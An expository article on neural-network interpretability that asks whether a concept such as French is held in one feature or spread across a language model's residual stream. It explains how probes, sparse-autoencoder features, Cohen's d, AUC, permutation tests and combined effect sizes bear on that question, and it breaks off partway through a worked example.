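# Is a concept held in one feature or spread across the residual stream? What per-feature effect sizes can and cannot show

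## What does it mean for a concept to sit in one feature?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, and they often ask where in them a given concept sits. For example, a model that continues French sentences in French must somehow keep track of the language. It could use one number that is high for French and low for everything else, or a pattern over thousands of numbers, none of which means much alone.

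Researchers have found evidence that a concept can sit in one feature and that it can be spread across many. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) identified single neurons that respond almost only to French text. Setting one of them to zero in a model with 70 million parameters raised the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) by 8% on French and barely changed it on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) describes a method that switches a model's output to French by overwriting 400 of the 4,096 numbers the model holds for each token, and 152 of those 400 are also in the set for Spanish. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed one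 sparse feature in Google's Gemma 2 models and moved the output into a chosen language, with up to 90% success across four languages that included French.

These experiments place a concept in one unit, in 400 numbers, and in one number. They disagree partly because they look at different sets of numbers, and partly because they do not all test the same claim when they ask whether a concept is "in" something.

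### The residual stream, neurons and directions

Current language models are transformers: stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps one vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as

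hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l. The attention block, Attn, moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Its input is h′ₗ, the stream with attention's output already added. Applying the formula layer after layer shows that the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Any information a late layer uses about the language of a text has to reach it through these vectors.

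Inside the MLP, the model expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back. The entries of that longer list are the neurons. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, single neurons are natural places to look for meaning, and researchers say they form a privileged basis. The coordinates of the residual stream are not privileged in this way, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and leave the model's computation unchanged. So there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent French, and good reason to look also along directions that combine several coordinates. To measure a direction φ, a researcher computes the projection φ · h, which is also a single number.

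The linear representation hypothesis proposes that concepts correspond to directions in the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, projecting the stream onto a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the stream pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

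A feature, in the broad sense, is any single number that a researcher reads from the activations and scores on its own, such as a neuron, a coordinate, a projection on a direction, or a unit of the sparse autoencoders described below. Gurnee and colleagues instead use the word for a recognisable property of the text, while Barez and colleagues reserve it for something that both predicts a concept and affects behaviour related to it. The broad sense is useful here because it does not assume that a number tracks French or that the model uses it, which are the points in dispute.

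### Linear probes

To test whether the stream carries a concept, researchers train a linear probe. They collect French and non-French texts, record the activations, average them over the tokens of each text, and fit a vector of weights θ so that the score θ · h is high for French and low otherwise. A whole-space probe uses the full vector, so it has 4,096 weights in a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream.

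A top-k probe is a classifier trained on only k features. To choose them, the researcher scores every feature alone, for instance by the absolute difference between its averages in the two classes, and keeps the k best. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) builds its probes this way on sparse-autoencoder features. Gurnee and colleagues worked with neurons, using several selection rules and varying k from 256 down to 1. At k = 1 the probe is a threshold on one neuron, so a search over thousands of neurons can identify a single "French neuron".

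### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for why concepts do not each get their own neuron is that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model gives each concept its own direction, and these directions are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. A strong signal along one direction therefore leaks a little into others, which is called interference. Individual neurons also become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

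Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the phrase "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. They found three in the same layer, each of which also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed, because the unrelated phrases that activate one neuron mostly don't activate the other two. Superposition explains this well, but Barez and colleagues warn that in large models it remains a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

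A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few active features from a very large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built them for the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder computes the value of feature i from the residual-stream vector x:

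fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ holds that feature's encoder weights and bᵢ is an offset. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features are exactly off for any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that feature i stands for in the residual stream, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of it present. Training minimises the average of

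‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That figure is worth keeping in mind: a concept that lives in the unexplained remainder will show up in no SAE feature at all. Nor does sparsity guarantee that the features match human concepts, a point that Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, make about SAEs for vision models.

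The decoder equation also ties probes and SAE features together. If a probe has weights w, then, leaving constants aside,

w · x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ)

so the probe's score is approximately a sum with one term per feature: how active the feature is, times how well its direction lines up with the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this identity to list the features that a given probe draws on. One large term may account for nearly all of a French probe's score. So may a thousand small ones, and the probe's accuracy alone cannot tell a researcher which.

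### Four claims behind "the concept is localised"

Somebody who reports that a model has a French feature may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own measurement.

| Claim | What it means for French | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| One feature separates the classes | Some feature takes clearly different values on French and on other text | Each feature's own score on held-out text: Cohen's d, AUC, or accuracy with a threshold |
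| A few features suffice | A classifier that sees a handful of features does as well as one that sees everything | A top-k probe against a whole-space probe, for growing k |
| Nothing else carries the concept | With those features gone, French can no longer be read from the activations | Removing the features, training a fresh probe on what is left, and comparing it with chance |
| The model uses the feature | The model's own handling of French depends on it | Changing the feature, within the range it takes on real text, and observing the output |

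The easiest claim to test is that a feature separates text with the concept from text without it, though separation is a matter of degree. The most common score is Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's averages in the two classes, measured in standard deviations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks SAE features by how well each one distinguishes reasoning text from other text. The top hundred had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Those are medium to large effects by the usual conventions, but two distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart still overlap a great deal. The scores also don't show how much of the information in the hundred features is redundant.

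A few features suffice for a concept if a probe on them does about as well as a probe on the whole space, not merely better than chance. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a test of this kind on BERT, an early transformer. A classifier of parts of speech reached 96.0% accuracy with all neurons, 90.2% with only the best-ranked fifth and 28.5% with a random fifth. So the ranking found neurons that matter, but a fifth of the network is more than a few neurons, and accuracy was still about six points lower than with all of them. On a harder syntactic task, a random fifth did well in some models, which the paper attributes to information being spread out and therefore redundant.

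Within a stated set of features, a concept is concentrated when one or a few of them carry nearly all the linear separation available, and distributed when reaching that separation takes many. It is redundant when several features each carry much the same information about it. A concept can be both concentrated and redundant, for example when one feature achieves nearly all the separation and any of five others would do so equally well.

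When a concept is stored redundantly, one feature can predict it perfectly even though other features also carry it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example, in which a model writes a yes-or-no answer y into two coordinates, so that h = (y, y). The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, and a top-1 probe on it matches a probe on the whole space. If that coordinate is deleted, the old probe fails, but a new one trained on the remaining (0, y) recovers the answer without loss. High scores on the first two claims therefore don't support the third, that nothing else carries the concept. Testing the third claim requires training a second probe after the deletion.

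Use is a claim about the model, whereas the other three are about what an outside observer can read. Che and Li (2026) make finer distinctions in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separating association (the feature tracks the concept), control (editing it changes behaviour), sufficiency (copying its natural value from one input into another reproduces the behaviour) and use (the behaviour depends on it). Their "sufficiency" is about what the model does, not whether a few features are enough for a classifier. They separate control from use because steering (adding a feature's direction to the activations) can push the feature far outside its values on real text and may trigger processes the model does not ordinarily run.

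The findings on language identity look less contradictory once these claims are separated. The 90% success rate of Chou and colleagues is evidence of control. The loss increases that Gurnee and colleagues measured are evidence of use, strong in the small model and weak in the large one. The increase in the large model may be slight because the model spreads French over many neurons, or because it holds several good copies, so that losing one has little effect. Removing a single neuron cannot show which explanation is right.

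In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) searched the SAE features of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for ones that fire on all of 100 sample sentences in a language but not on strings of random tokens. Usually fewer than five per language passed this filter, and in every language they analysed except English, one was much stronger than the rest. When they removed the top two in each layer, the model's loss rose substantially for that language and hardly at all for others. That is good evidence for separation and for use. It does not show that a few features suffice, because "fewer than five" only counts the features that passed the filter, and nobody compared them with a whole-space probe. The experiment also did not include a fresh probe on what was left after the removal. For English, removing the features changed almost nothing, and Wong and colleagues suspect that English is mixed in with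 general concepts across many SAE features.

### Grandmother cells and population codes

Neuroscientists debated this question earlier, about neurons. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that fires when, and only when, a person perceives their grandmother, whether by face, voice or name. Jerome Lettvin coined the term around 1969 in a course at MIT, and for years people used it mostly as a joke or a straw man. The opposing view, called population or distributed coding, is that a pattern of activity across a large group of neurons identifies the grandmother, and that each of those neurons also takes part in the patterns for other people. In 2005, researchers recording from patients with epilepsy reported neurons that responded to one celebrity, most famously Jennifer Aniston. They took this as evidence of sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons represents each person. The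 recordings could not show that a neuron was the only one for Aniston, or that it would respond to nobody else.

Gurnee and colleagues map these positions onto language models. A neuron with a single meaning corresponds to local coding, a small set of neurons in superposition to sparse coding, and a concept that needs a whole layer to population coding. The mapping is helpful, but it hides a difference in definitions. In *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*, Masquelier and Kheradpisheh (2018) define a code as localist when each neuron responds to only one category of stimulus, and as distributed when each neuron responds to several, so that its activity alone is ambiguous. This definition depends on how many stimuli excite a given neuron, not on how many neurons respond to a given stimulus, so a localist network may hold many copies of each specialised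 cell. Lettvin's fictional surgeon likewise removed several thousand "mother cells" to cure a patient's obsession with his mother. Other definitions are stricter. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* quotes one that requires a single neuron to supply all the information that a stimulus occurred.

"Is French in one feature?" combines two separate questions: how many features carry the concept, and how many concepts activate a given feature. Ranking features by Cohen's d, with French in one class and other text in the other, only partly answers the first question and doesn't address the second. A neuron could have a very large d for French and respond just as strongly to legal Latin, provided the comparison texts contained none. The French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found do fire outside French, for instance on French names. They consider it extremely difficult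 to prove that any neuron has a single meaning, because a rare second trigger can go unnoticed among billions of tokens. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh describe a similar problem in studying brains, where researchers can only test a limited set of stimuli.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, tested the grandmother-cell idea directly in language models. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they chose the neuron that responded most strongly and steadily across varied prompts about that entity. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the sign of that neuron's activity and amplifying it damaged recall of the entity without otherwise disrupting the model in 131 of the 200 cases. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models. This is evidence that some models use some very selective neurons. It does not show whether other neurons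 also carry the same entity, which the localist definition allows.

### The puzzle

Scoring every feature separately is the quickest way to look for a concept, while training a probe on the whole residual stream is the most thorough linear method. Their results often differ more than one would expect.

Sometimes a probe detects a concept well while SAE features do poorly. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports this in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. It measures performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases flagged. For strands, a common element of protein structure, a probe on the raw activations reached 0.82 and the best single SAE feature reached 0.51. A probe on all the SAE features together recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1 across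 the structural concepts in the same part of the model, so the features together held most of the information, but no single feature held enough of it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows a similar gap in artificial activations with built-in concepts. Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 and an AUC of 0.9999 (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one), while the best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Noisy labels cannot explain this gap because the correct labels are known by construction.

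*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces probe outputs back to individual features, with results that differ by concept. A small set of word-related features from early layers largely explains the toxicity probe's output. Individual features only weakly predict the outputs of the sentiment and reasoning probes, although these probes read the same residual stream.

A single feature with a very large effect size can classify new texts better than a probe trained on the whole residual stream. If the feature is a projection onto some direction, the probe could have used that same direction, so the best possible linear classifier on the whole stream does at least as well as the feature. A trained probe can still do worse, because its thousands of weights are fitted to a limited number of labelled texts, and the new texts may be of a different kind.

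## What does Cohen's d say about a single feature?

Most reports that a concept sits in one feature rest on a value of Cohen's d. To compute it, researchers run the model on texts with the concept (positives) and texts without it (negatives), and reduce each text to one value of the feature. If x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the feature's averages over the positives and the negatives, then

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s

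The pooled standard deviation s combines the spread inside the two classes:

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts in the two classes, and s₁ and s₀ are the feature's standard deviations within each class. If a French feature averages 5 on French texts and 2 on other texts, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, then d = 1.5.

Dividing by s removes the feature's units, so a researcher can compare a neuron whose values stay below 1 with an SAE feature whose values run into the hundreds. But d then doesn't show how large the raw difference is. For this reason, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses d to compare sets of training runs, also reports the raw difference wherever its size matters.

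Cohen's d is usually labelled small (0.2), medium (0.5) or large (0.8). Jacob Cohen proposed these labels for behavioural scientists planning experiments. He warned that they are relative to the field and the research method, and recommended them only where no better standard exists. Interpretability researchers have adopted them too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, for example, uses all three values as cut-offs for sorting features into categories. For a feature that is supposed to detect a concept, a better standard is how often it correctly indicates whether the concept is present.

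### From d to AUC

If a feature's values are normally distributed, d determines its AUC, the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Suppose the values have mean μ₁ in the positives and μ₀ in the negatives, and the same standard deviation σ in both. Draw one value from each class, X₁ and X₀. Their difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The positive scores higher when this difference is above zero, so

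AUC = P(X₁ − X₀ > 0) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ√2)) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The best threshold lies halfway between the two means. With equally many positives and negatives, it classifies a share Φ(d/2) of the texts correctly.

| d | Cohen's label | AUC | Accuracy of the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 0.56 | 54% |
| 0.8 | large | 0.71 | 66% |
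| 2 | none | 0.92 | 84% |
| 3 | none | 0.98 | 93% |

A feature with a "large" effect (d = 0.8) is therefore a poor detector. It misclassifies about a third of the texts, while guessing would misclassify half. Even at d = 3, it would misclassify one text in fifteen.

### Features that are usually off

The table assumes normal distributions, but SAE features are far from normal because most are exactly zero on any given token. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly normal distributions for the features it plots from SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. However, one of those SAEs has about 16,000 features with only about 116 active at a time, so its average feature is off on more than 99% of tokens. At that sparsity, a normal curve can fit only a feature that is active unusually often or the values a feature takes when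 it is on.

The normal formula can overstate the AUC of a feature that has only two values, 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. If such a feature fires on 60% of the positives and none of the negatives, and the classes are the same size, the means differ by 0.6. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the positives and 0 in the negatives, so the pooled variance is 0.12 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.35. This makes d about 1.73, and the normal formula gives an AUC of 0.89. The true AUC is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.80, because the positive scores higher in 60% of the pairs and the other 40% are ties at zero, which count as half a win each.

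The same reasoning works for any on/off feature. Let p₁ and p₀ be its firing rates in the positives and the negatives. The positive wins outright when it fires and the negative doesn't, and the two tie when both fire or neither does:

AUC = p₁(1 − p₀) + ½[p₁p₀ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₀)] = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)/2

So the AUC of an on/off feature depends only on the gap between its firing rates. The effect size of the same feature, for classes of equal size, is

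d = (p₁ − p₀) / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / 2)

A feature that fires on 10% of the positives and never on a negative has a d of about 0.47, which Cohen would call small to medium, and an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. Although every text it fires on is a positive, both scores are low because they average over all positives, including the 90% on which the feature is off. The feature is a poor French detector, but it might respond only to French, or only to one kind of French text.

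This feature's d also depends on the share of texts that are positives. The pooled standard deviation weights each class by its size, and the negatives contribute no variance because the feature is always zero on them. If only 1% of the texts are positives, the pooled standard deviation falls from 0.21 to 0.03 and d rises from 0.47 to 3.3, even though the feature behaves exactly as before and its AUC is still 0.55. A large d from a dataset with few positives therefore needs checking, and the quickest way is to look at the firing rates.

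The normal formula can also underestimate the AUC. Suppose a feature fires on every positive and no negative, and its strength on the positives follows an exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation 1. Whether the feature fires separates the classes perfectly, so the AUC is 1. But d is only 1.41, because the uneven strength inflates the spread, and the formula gives an AUC of 0.84.

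How often a feature is off also depends on the unit of analysis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* takes each feature's highest value over a 64-token text. A feature that fires on 0.7% of tokens, scattered at random, would fire at least once in more than a third of such texts. Even with this pooling, the normal formula for converting d to AUC overestimates AUC. The paper's top hundred features of Gemma 3 4B, ranked by AUC, had an average d of 0.830, which the formula converts to an AUC of 0.72, but their average AUC was 0.667. Part of the gap may come from ties, since the paper's AUC formula gives no credit for ties, including pairs of zeros.

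### Other ways to rank features

Researchers also rank features by scores other than d. Gurnee and colleagues' rules for choosing neurons included the raw difference in means, the F-statistic and mutual information. The F-statistic compares the spread between class averages with the spread within classes. With two classes it equals d² × n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), and because every feature is scored on the same texts, it ranks them in the same order as |d|. The raw difference gives a different order because features with large values tend to have large differences whether or not the classes overlap.

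Mutual information is the average number of bits that the feature's value provides about the label. It ranges from 0 to 1 when there are equally many positives and negatives. Fereidouni and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance between a feature's distributions in the different classes. For two equally common classes, the square of this distance is the mutual information. They chose it because averages and on/off counts don't capture differences in the distributions' shapes.

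The firing-rate ratio divides p₁ by p₀. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* adds 0.01 to both rates so that the ratio stays finite. The table below shows that version and the other scores for five invented features, with classes of equal size.

| Feature | d | AUC | Mutual information (bits) | Firing-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 60% of positives, no negatives | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.396 | 61 |
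| Fires on 10% of positives, no negatives | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.052 | 11 |
| Fires on 90% of positives, 70% of negatives | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 1.3 |
| Fires on all positives with uneven strength, no negatives | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 101 |
| Is 0 or 10 on positives, equally often; always 5 on negatives | 0 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.5 |

The second and third features show the most common disagreement between the measures. The feature that fires often and unselectively scores slightly better on d and AUC, while the one that fires rarely but precisely scores slightly better on mutual information and far better on the firing-rate ratio. The first and fourth features swap ranks between d and AUC because d is sensitive to uneven strength and AUC only to order. The last feature identifies every text perfectly, but d and AUC miss it because its average is the same in both classes. A threshold can't use it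 well either, so a score near zero is fair for questions about linear separation.

Ratios also have a weakness, because they don't reflect how much evidence they are based on. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports this problem in matching SAE features to tokens. The first attempt ranked features by how often they fire, and returned features that are always on, with "the" as their top token. The second attempt ranked them by how much more common a token is where the feature fires than in the text overall. If a feature fires F times in N tokens and fires on all c occurrences of a rare token, this ratio is (c/F)/(c/N) = N/F, which does not depend on c. The twelve features ranked most selective had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for the planned ablation experiments.

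*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found substantial overlap between its top hundred features by d, by AUC and by firing-rate ratio. This is weak evidence that the choice of score makes little difference in practice, because the paper discarded every feature with d below 0.3 or AUC below 0.6 before ranking. An on/off feature that never fires on negatives needs to fire on at least 20% of positives to reach an AUC of 0.6, so the filter removed features that fire rarely but only on positives, which are the ones on which the scores differ most. The lists by AUC and by firing-rate ratio have the same average d and the same average AUC to three decimals, which suggests that few features remained to rank.

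### The largest of many scores

All these scores are estimates from a limited number of texts. The standard error of d, meaning the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is approximately

SE(d) ≈ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀ + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀)))

With 50 texts per class and no real difference, the standard error of d is √0.04 = 0.2, so a feature that the researcher picked in advance will rarely show a d beyond ±0.4 by chance. But researchers who search an SAE score every feature and report the best. An SAE of the small model GPT-2 commonly has 24,576 features. If all of them were pure noise, the most extreme would typically have an absolute d of about 0.85, a little over four standard errors from zero. The search would then turn up a "large" effect even though no feature had anything to do with the concept.

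Noise produces smaller values of d when there are more texts. With 1,000 texts per class, the largest is only about 0.19. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* used that many, so chance cannot explain its top features, whose average d is about 0.6 or higher.

Selection also inflates the scores of features that really differ between the classes. If a hundred features each have a true d of 0.5 and are scored on 50 texts per class, the best of them will show a d of about 1.0, because its sample happened to exaggerate the difference. On fresh texts, its d will be about 0.5.

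The same bias appears whenever a researcher selects items by a score and then uses that score to describe the selected items. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, selected 129 of 512 SAE features by a statistic for how well they predict the sentiment of film reviews. The selected and rejected features differ on that statistic with d = 1.79, which he reads as a sign of genuine signal. But he formed the two groups by applying a cut-off to that statistic, and splitting pure normal noise into its top quarter and the rest gives a d of about 2.5.

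### Permutation tests

The figure of 0.85 assumes independent, normally distributed features, and SAE features are neither. A permutation test avoids both assumptions by shuffling the data to estimate what differences chance would produce. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* describes the simplest form, for two sets of 13 training runs. The test pools the 26 results, splits them at random into two groups of 13, recomputes the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.

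For a search over features, the researcher shuffles the labels of the texts, rescores every feature, and records only the largest score. Repeating this shows how large the largest score gets by chance. Shuffling only the labels preserves the many zeros in the activations and the correlations between features.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran such a test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. They asked it introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. They looked for SAE features that were more active in introspective answers with a philosophical vocabulary. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference in means among 32,000 features averaged 1.43. The real maximum was 31.55, which no shuffle reached. The shuffles treat all answers as independent although the model wrote 100 to each prompt,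 so they probably understate chance variation. Even if chance maxima were ten times as large, they would average only about 14.

The choice of divisor also matters. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked features by a difference divided by the spread across all the features in the SAE, whereas d divides by the spread across texts. With random labels every feature's difference is tiny, so their divisor is tiny too, and they found that the standardised score was larger for random labels than for real ones. They therefore ran the test on raw differences. The feature at 31.55 ranked only 15th by their standardised score. The top-ranked feature had a raw difference of 11.87, also far above what the shuffles produced.

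A permutation test shows whether the top-ranked feature beats chance, but not whether the same feature would rank first again in another sample. To check this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the bootstrap, drawing 500 new samples from their own data with replacement and ranking the features each time. The top feature stayed first or second. Of two others they relied on, one ranged from 8th to 17th place and the other from 3rd to 22nd.

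### Corrections for many tests

An alternative is to compute a p-value for each feature and apply a stricter cut-off than the usual 0.05, which about 1,230 of 24,576 noise features would pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, without correcting for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. Without correction, some components correlate "significantly" with the sentiment of 300 film reviews, even though the network has learned nothing.

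The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 cut-off by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000002 for 24,576 features. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. With 50 texts per class, a feature needs an absolute d of about 1.0 to pass, and a feature with a true d of 0.8 would pass only about one time in six. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It tests the smallest p-value against the Bonferroni cut-off, the next against 0.05 divided by 24,575, and so on until one fails. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) chose Holm because they planned to interpret each surviving feature by hand, and 146 of their 24,576 features passed.

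The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. It suits a first screening, where missing a real feature is worse than checking a false one. Enkhbayar limits the same share with knockoffs, which are artificial copies that imitate the correlations between the features but carry no information about the label beyond what the real features carry. He keeps a feature only if a classifier relies on it clearly more than on its copy. He set the limit at 10%. The guarantee requires knowing how the features are distributed, and he approximated that with a normal distribution, which is doubtful for features with so many zeros.

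A feature that passes a correction probably does differ between the classes, but the difference may be small. Most of these p-values come from a t-statistic equal to d × √(n/2), where n is the number of texts per class. With 10,000 texts per class, a d of 0.1 gives a t of about 7, which passes any of these corrections even though the feature is too weak to be a useful detector.

### Scoring on held-out data

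Choosing features on one set of texts and measuring them on another corrects the top feature's inflated d, which neither a permutation test nor a multiple-comparisons correction can do. The second measurement played no part in the choice, so luck in the first sample doesn't carry over. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* splits its text three ways, with 60% for training the SAE, 20% for choosing and labelling features, and 20% for testing what they do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) likewise re-estimates the scores of its selected features on prompts not used to select them, and also applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

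A d measured on held-out texts is a reliable estimate only for texts of the same kind. If the positives differ from the negatives in some way besides the concept, the held-out texts will usually differ in that way too, and a feature that responds to that difference will score just as well on them. This could easily happen with the strongest feature in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, which has a d of 2.93 and responds to the word "keys".

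## How do the effect sizes of many features add up?

A Cohen's d measured on fresh texts is a fair score for one feature. A probe on the whole residual stream combines thousands of features, and how well it separates French from other text depends partly on whether those features make errors on the same texts, which no per-feature score measures.

### Separation along the best direction

For any set of features, let Δ be the vector of differences between each feature's averages in the two classes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features within a class. The diagonal of Σ holds each feature's variance, and the other entries measure how much two features rise and fall together among texts of the same class. Assume for now that Σ is the same for French and non-French text.

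The score of a linear classifier with weights w is a single number, so it has a Cohen's d of its own. Its class averages differ by wᵀΔ and its variance within a class is wᵀΣw, which gives

d(w) = wᵀΔ / √(wᵀΣw)

The weights that make this ratio largest are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. With those weights, the numerator is ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ and the denominator is the square root of the same quantity. The largest possible value, D, therefore satisfies

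D² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

D is the Mahalanobis distance between the classes, and it equals the Cohen's d of the best linear combination. For one feature, Δ is a single difference and Σ a single variance, so D is simply the size of d. If the features are jointly normal in each class, every weighted sum of them is normal too, and the conversion from d to AUC carries over:

AUC = Φ(D/√2)

Thompson (2026) uses this formula in *How Much Data is Enough?* to study how accurately a classifier could diagnose disease from many brain measurements. Su and Liu's more general version allows the classes to have different covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀. The best AUC is then Φ(√(Δᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₀)⁻¹Δ)), which reduces to Φ(D/√2) when the two matrices are equal. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version to study pairs of medical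 markers.

The link to effect sizes is clearer after dividing every feature by its standard deviation. Then Δ becomes the list of d values, Σ becomes the matrix R of correlations, and

D² = dᵀ R⁻¹ d

R holds correlations within the classes, which can differ a lot from correlations across a whole dataset. Suppose two features each have d = 2 and are uncorrelated among French texts and among other texts. In an even mixture of the two, their correlation is 0.5 because both are higher on French. A researcher who computes correlations on the mixture will overestimate how redundant the features are.

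### Many weak features

If the features are uncorrelated within the classes, D² is the sum of the squared effect sizes. Take 100 such features with d = 0.3. Each has an AUC of 0.58, and a search with 50 texts per class would not pick out any of them, since chance alone would produce larger values. Together they give D² = 100 × 0.09 = 9, so D = 3 and the AUC is 0.98. This is because, in the sum of the 100 features, the class averages differ by 100 × 0.3 = 30, while the standard deviation within each class is only √100 = 10.

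Weak features need to be numerous for their combined effect to matter. *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance* (Bansal and Pepe, 2011) works through an example modelled on CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. Its AUC is about 0.7 two years before symptoms, and at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, it detects 18% of cancers. Adding an equally good, uncorrelated marker would raise detection to only 28%, and adding one with an AUC of 0.6 instead would raise it to 21%.

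The features also need to be close to uncorrelated. If N features have the same d and every pair has the same correlation c, their sum has a class difference of Nd and a variance of N + N(N − 1)c, so

D² = N d² / (1 + (N − 1)c)

With c = 0.1, the same 100 features give D = 0.91 and an AUC of 0.74. Adding more such features hardly helps, because D cannot exceed d/√c, which is 0.95 here.

### Redundant strong features

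Suppose ten features each have d = 2.7 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Their squared effect sizes sum to 72.9, which would give D = 8.5 if they were uncorrelated. With the correlation, the formula gives D² = 72.9/9.1 = 8.01, so D = 2.83. One feature alone has an AUC of 0.972, and all ten together have an AUC of 0.977. The features mostly misclassify the same texts, so combining them corrects few errors.

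The best classifier on the hundred weak, uncorrelated features separates the classes slightly better than the best classifier on these ten features, even though the ten have much larger values of d.

### A helper feature

A feature with an effect size of zero can improve decoding. Suppose feature A responds to both French and formal writing and has d = 1 for French, while feature B responds only to formality. The French and non-French texts are equally formal, so B has d = 0 and an AUC of 0.5. Within each class, A and B correlate at 0.8.

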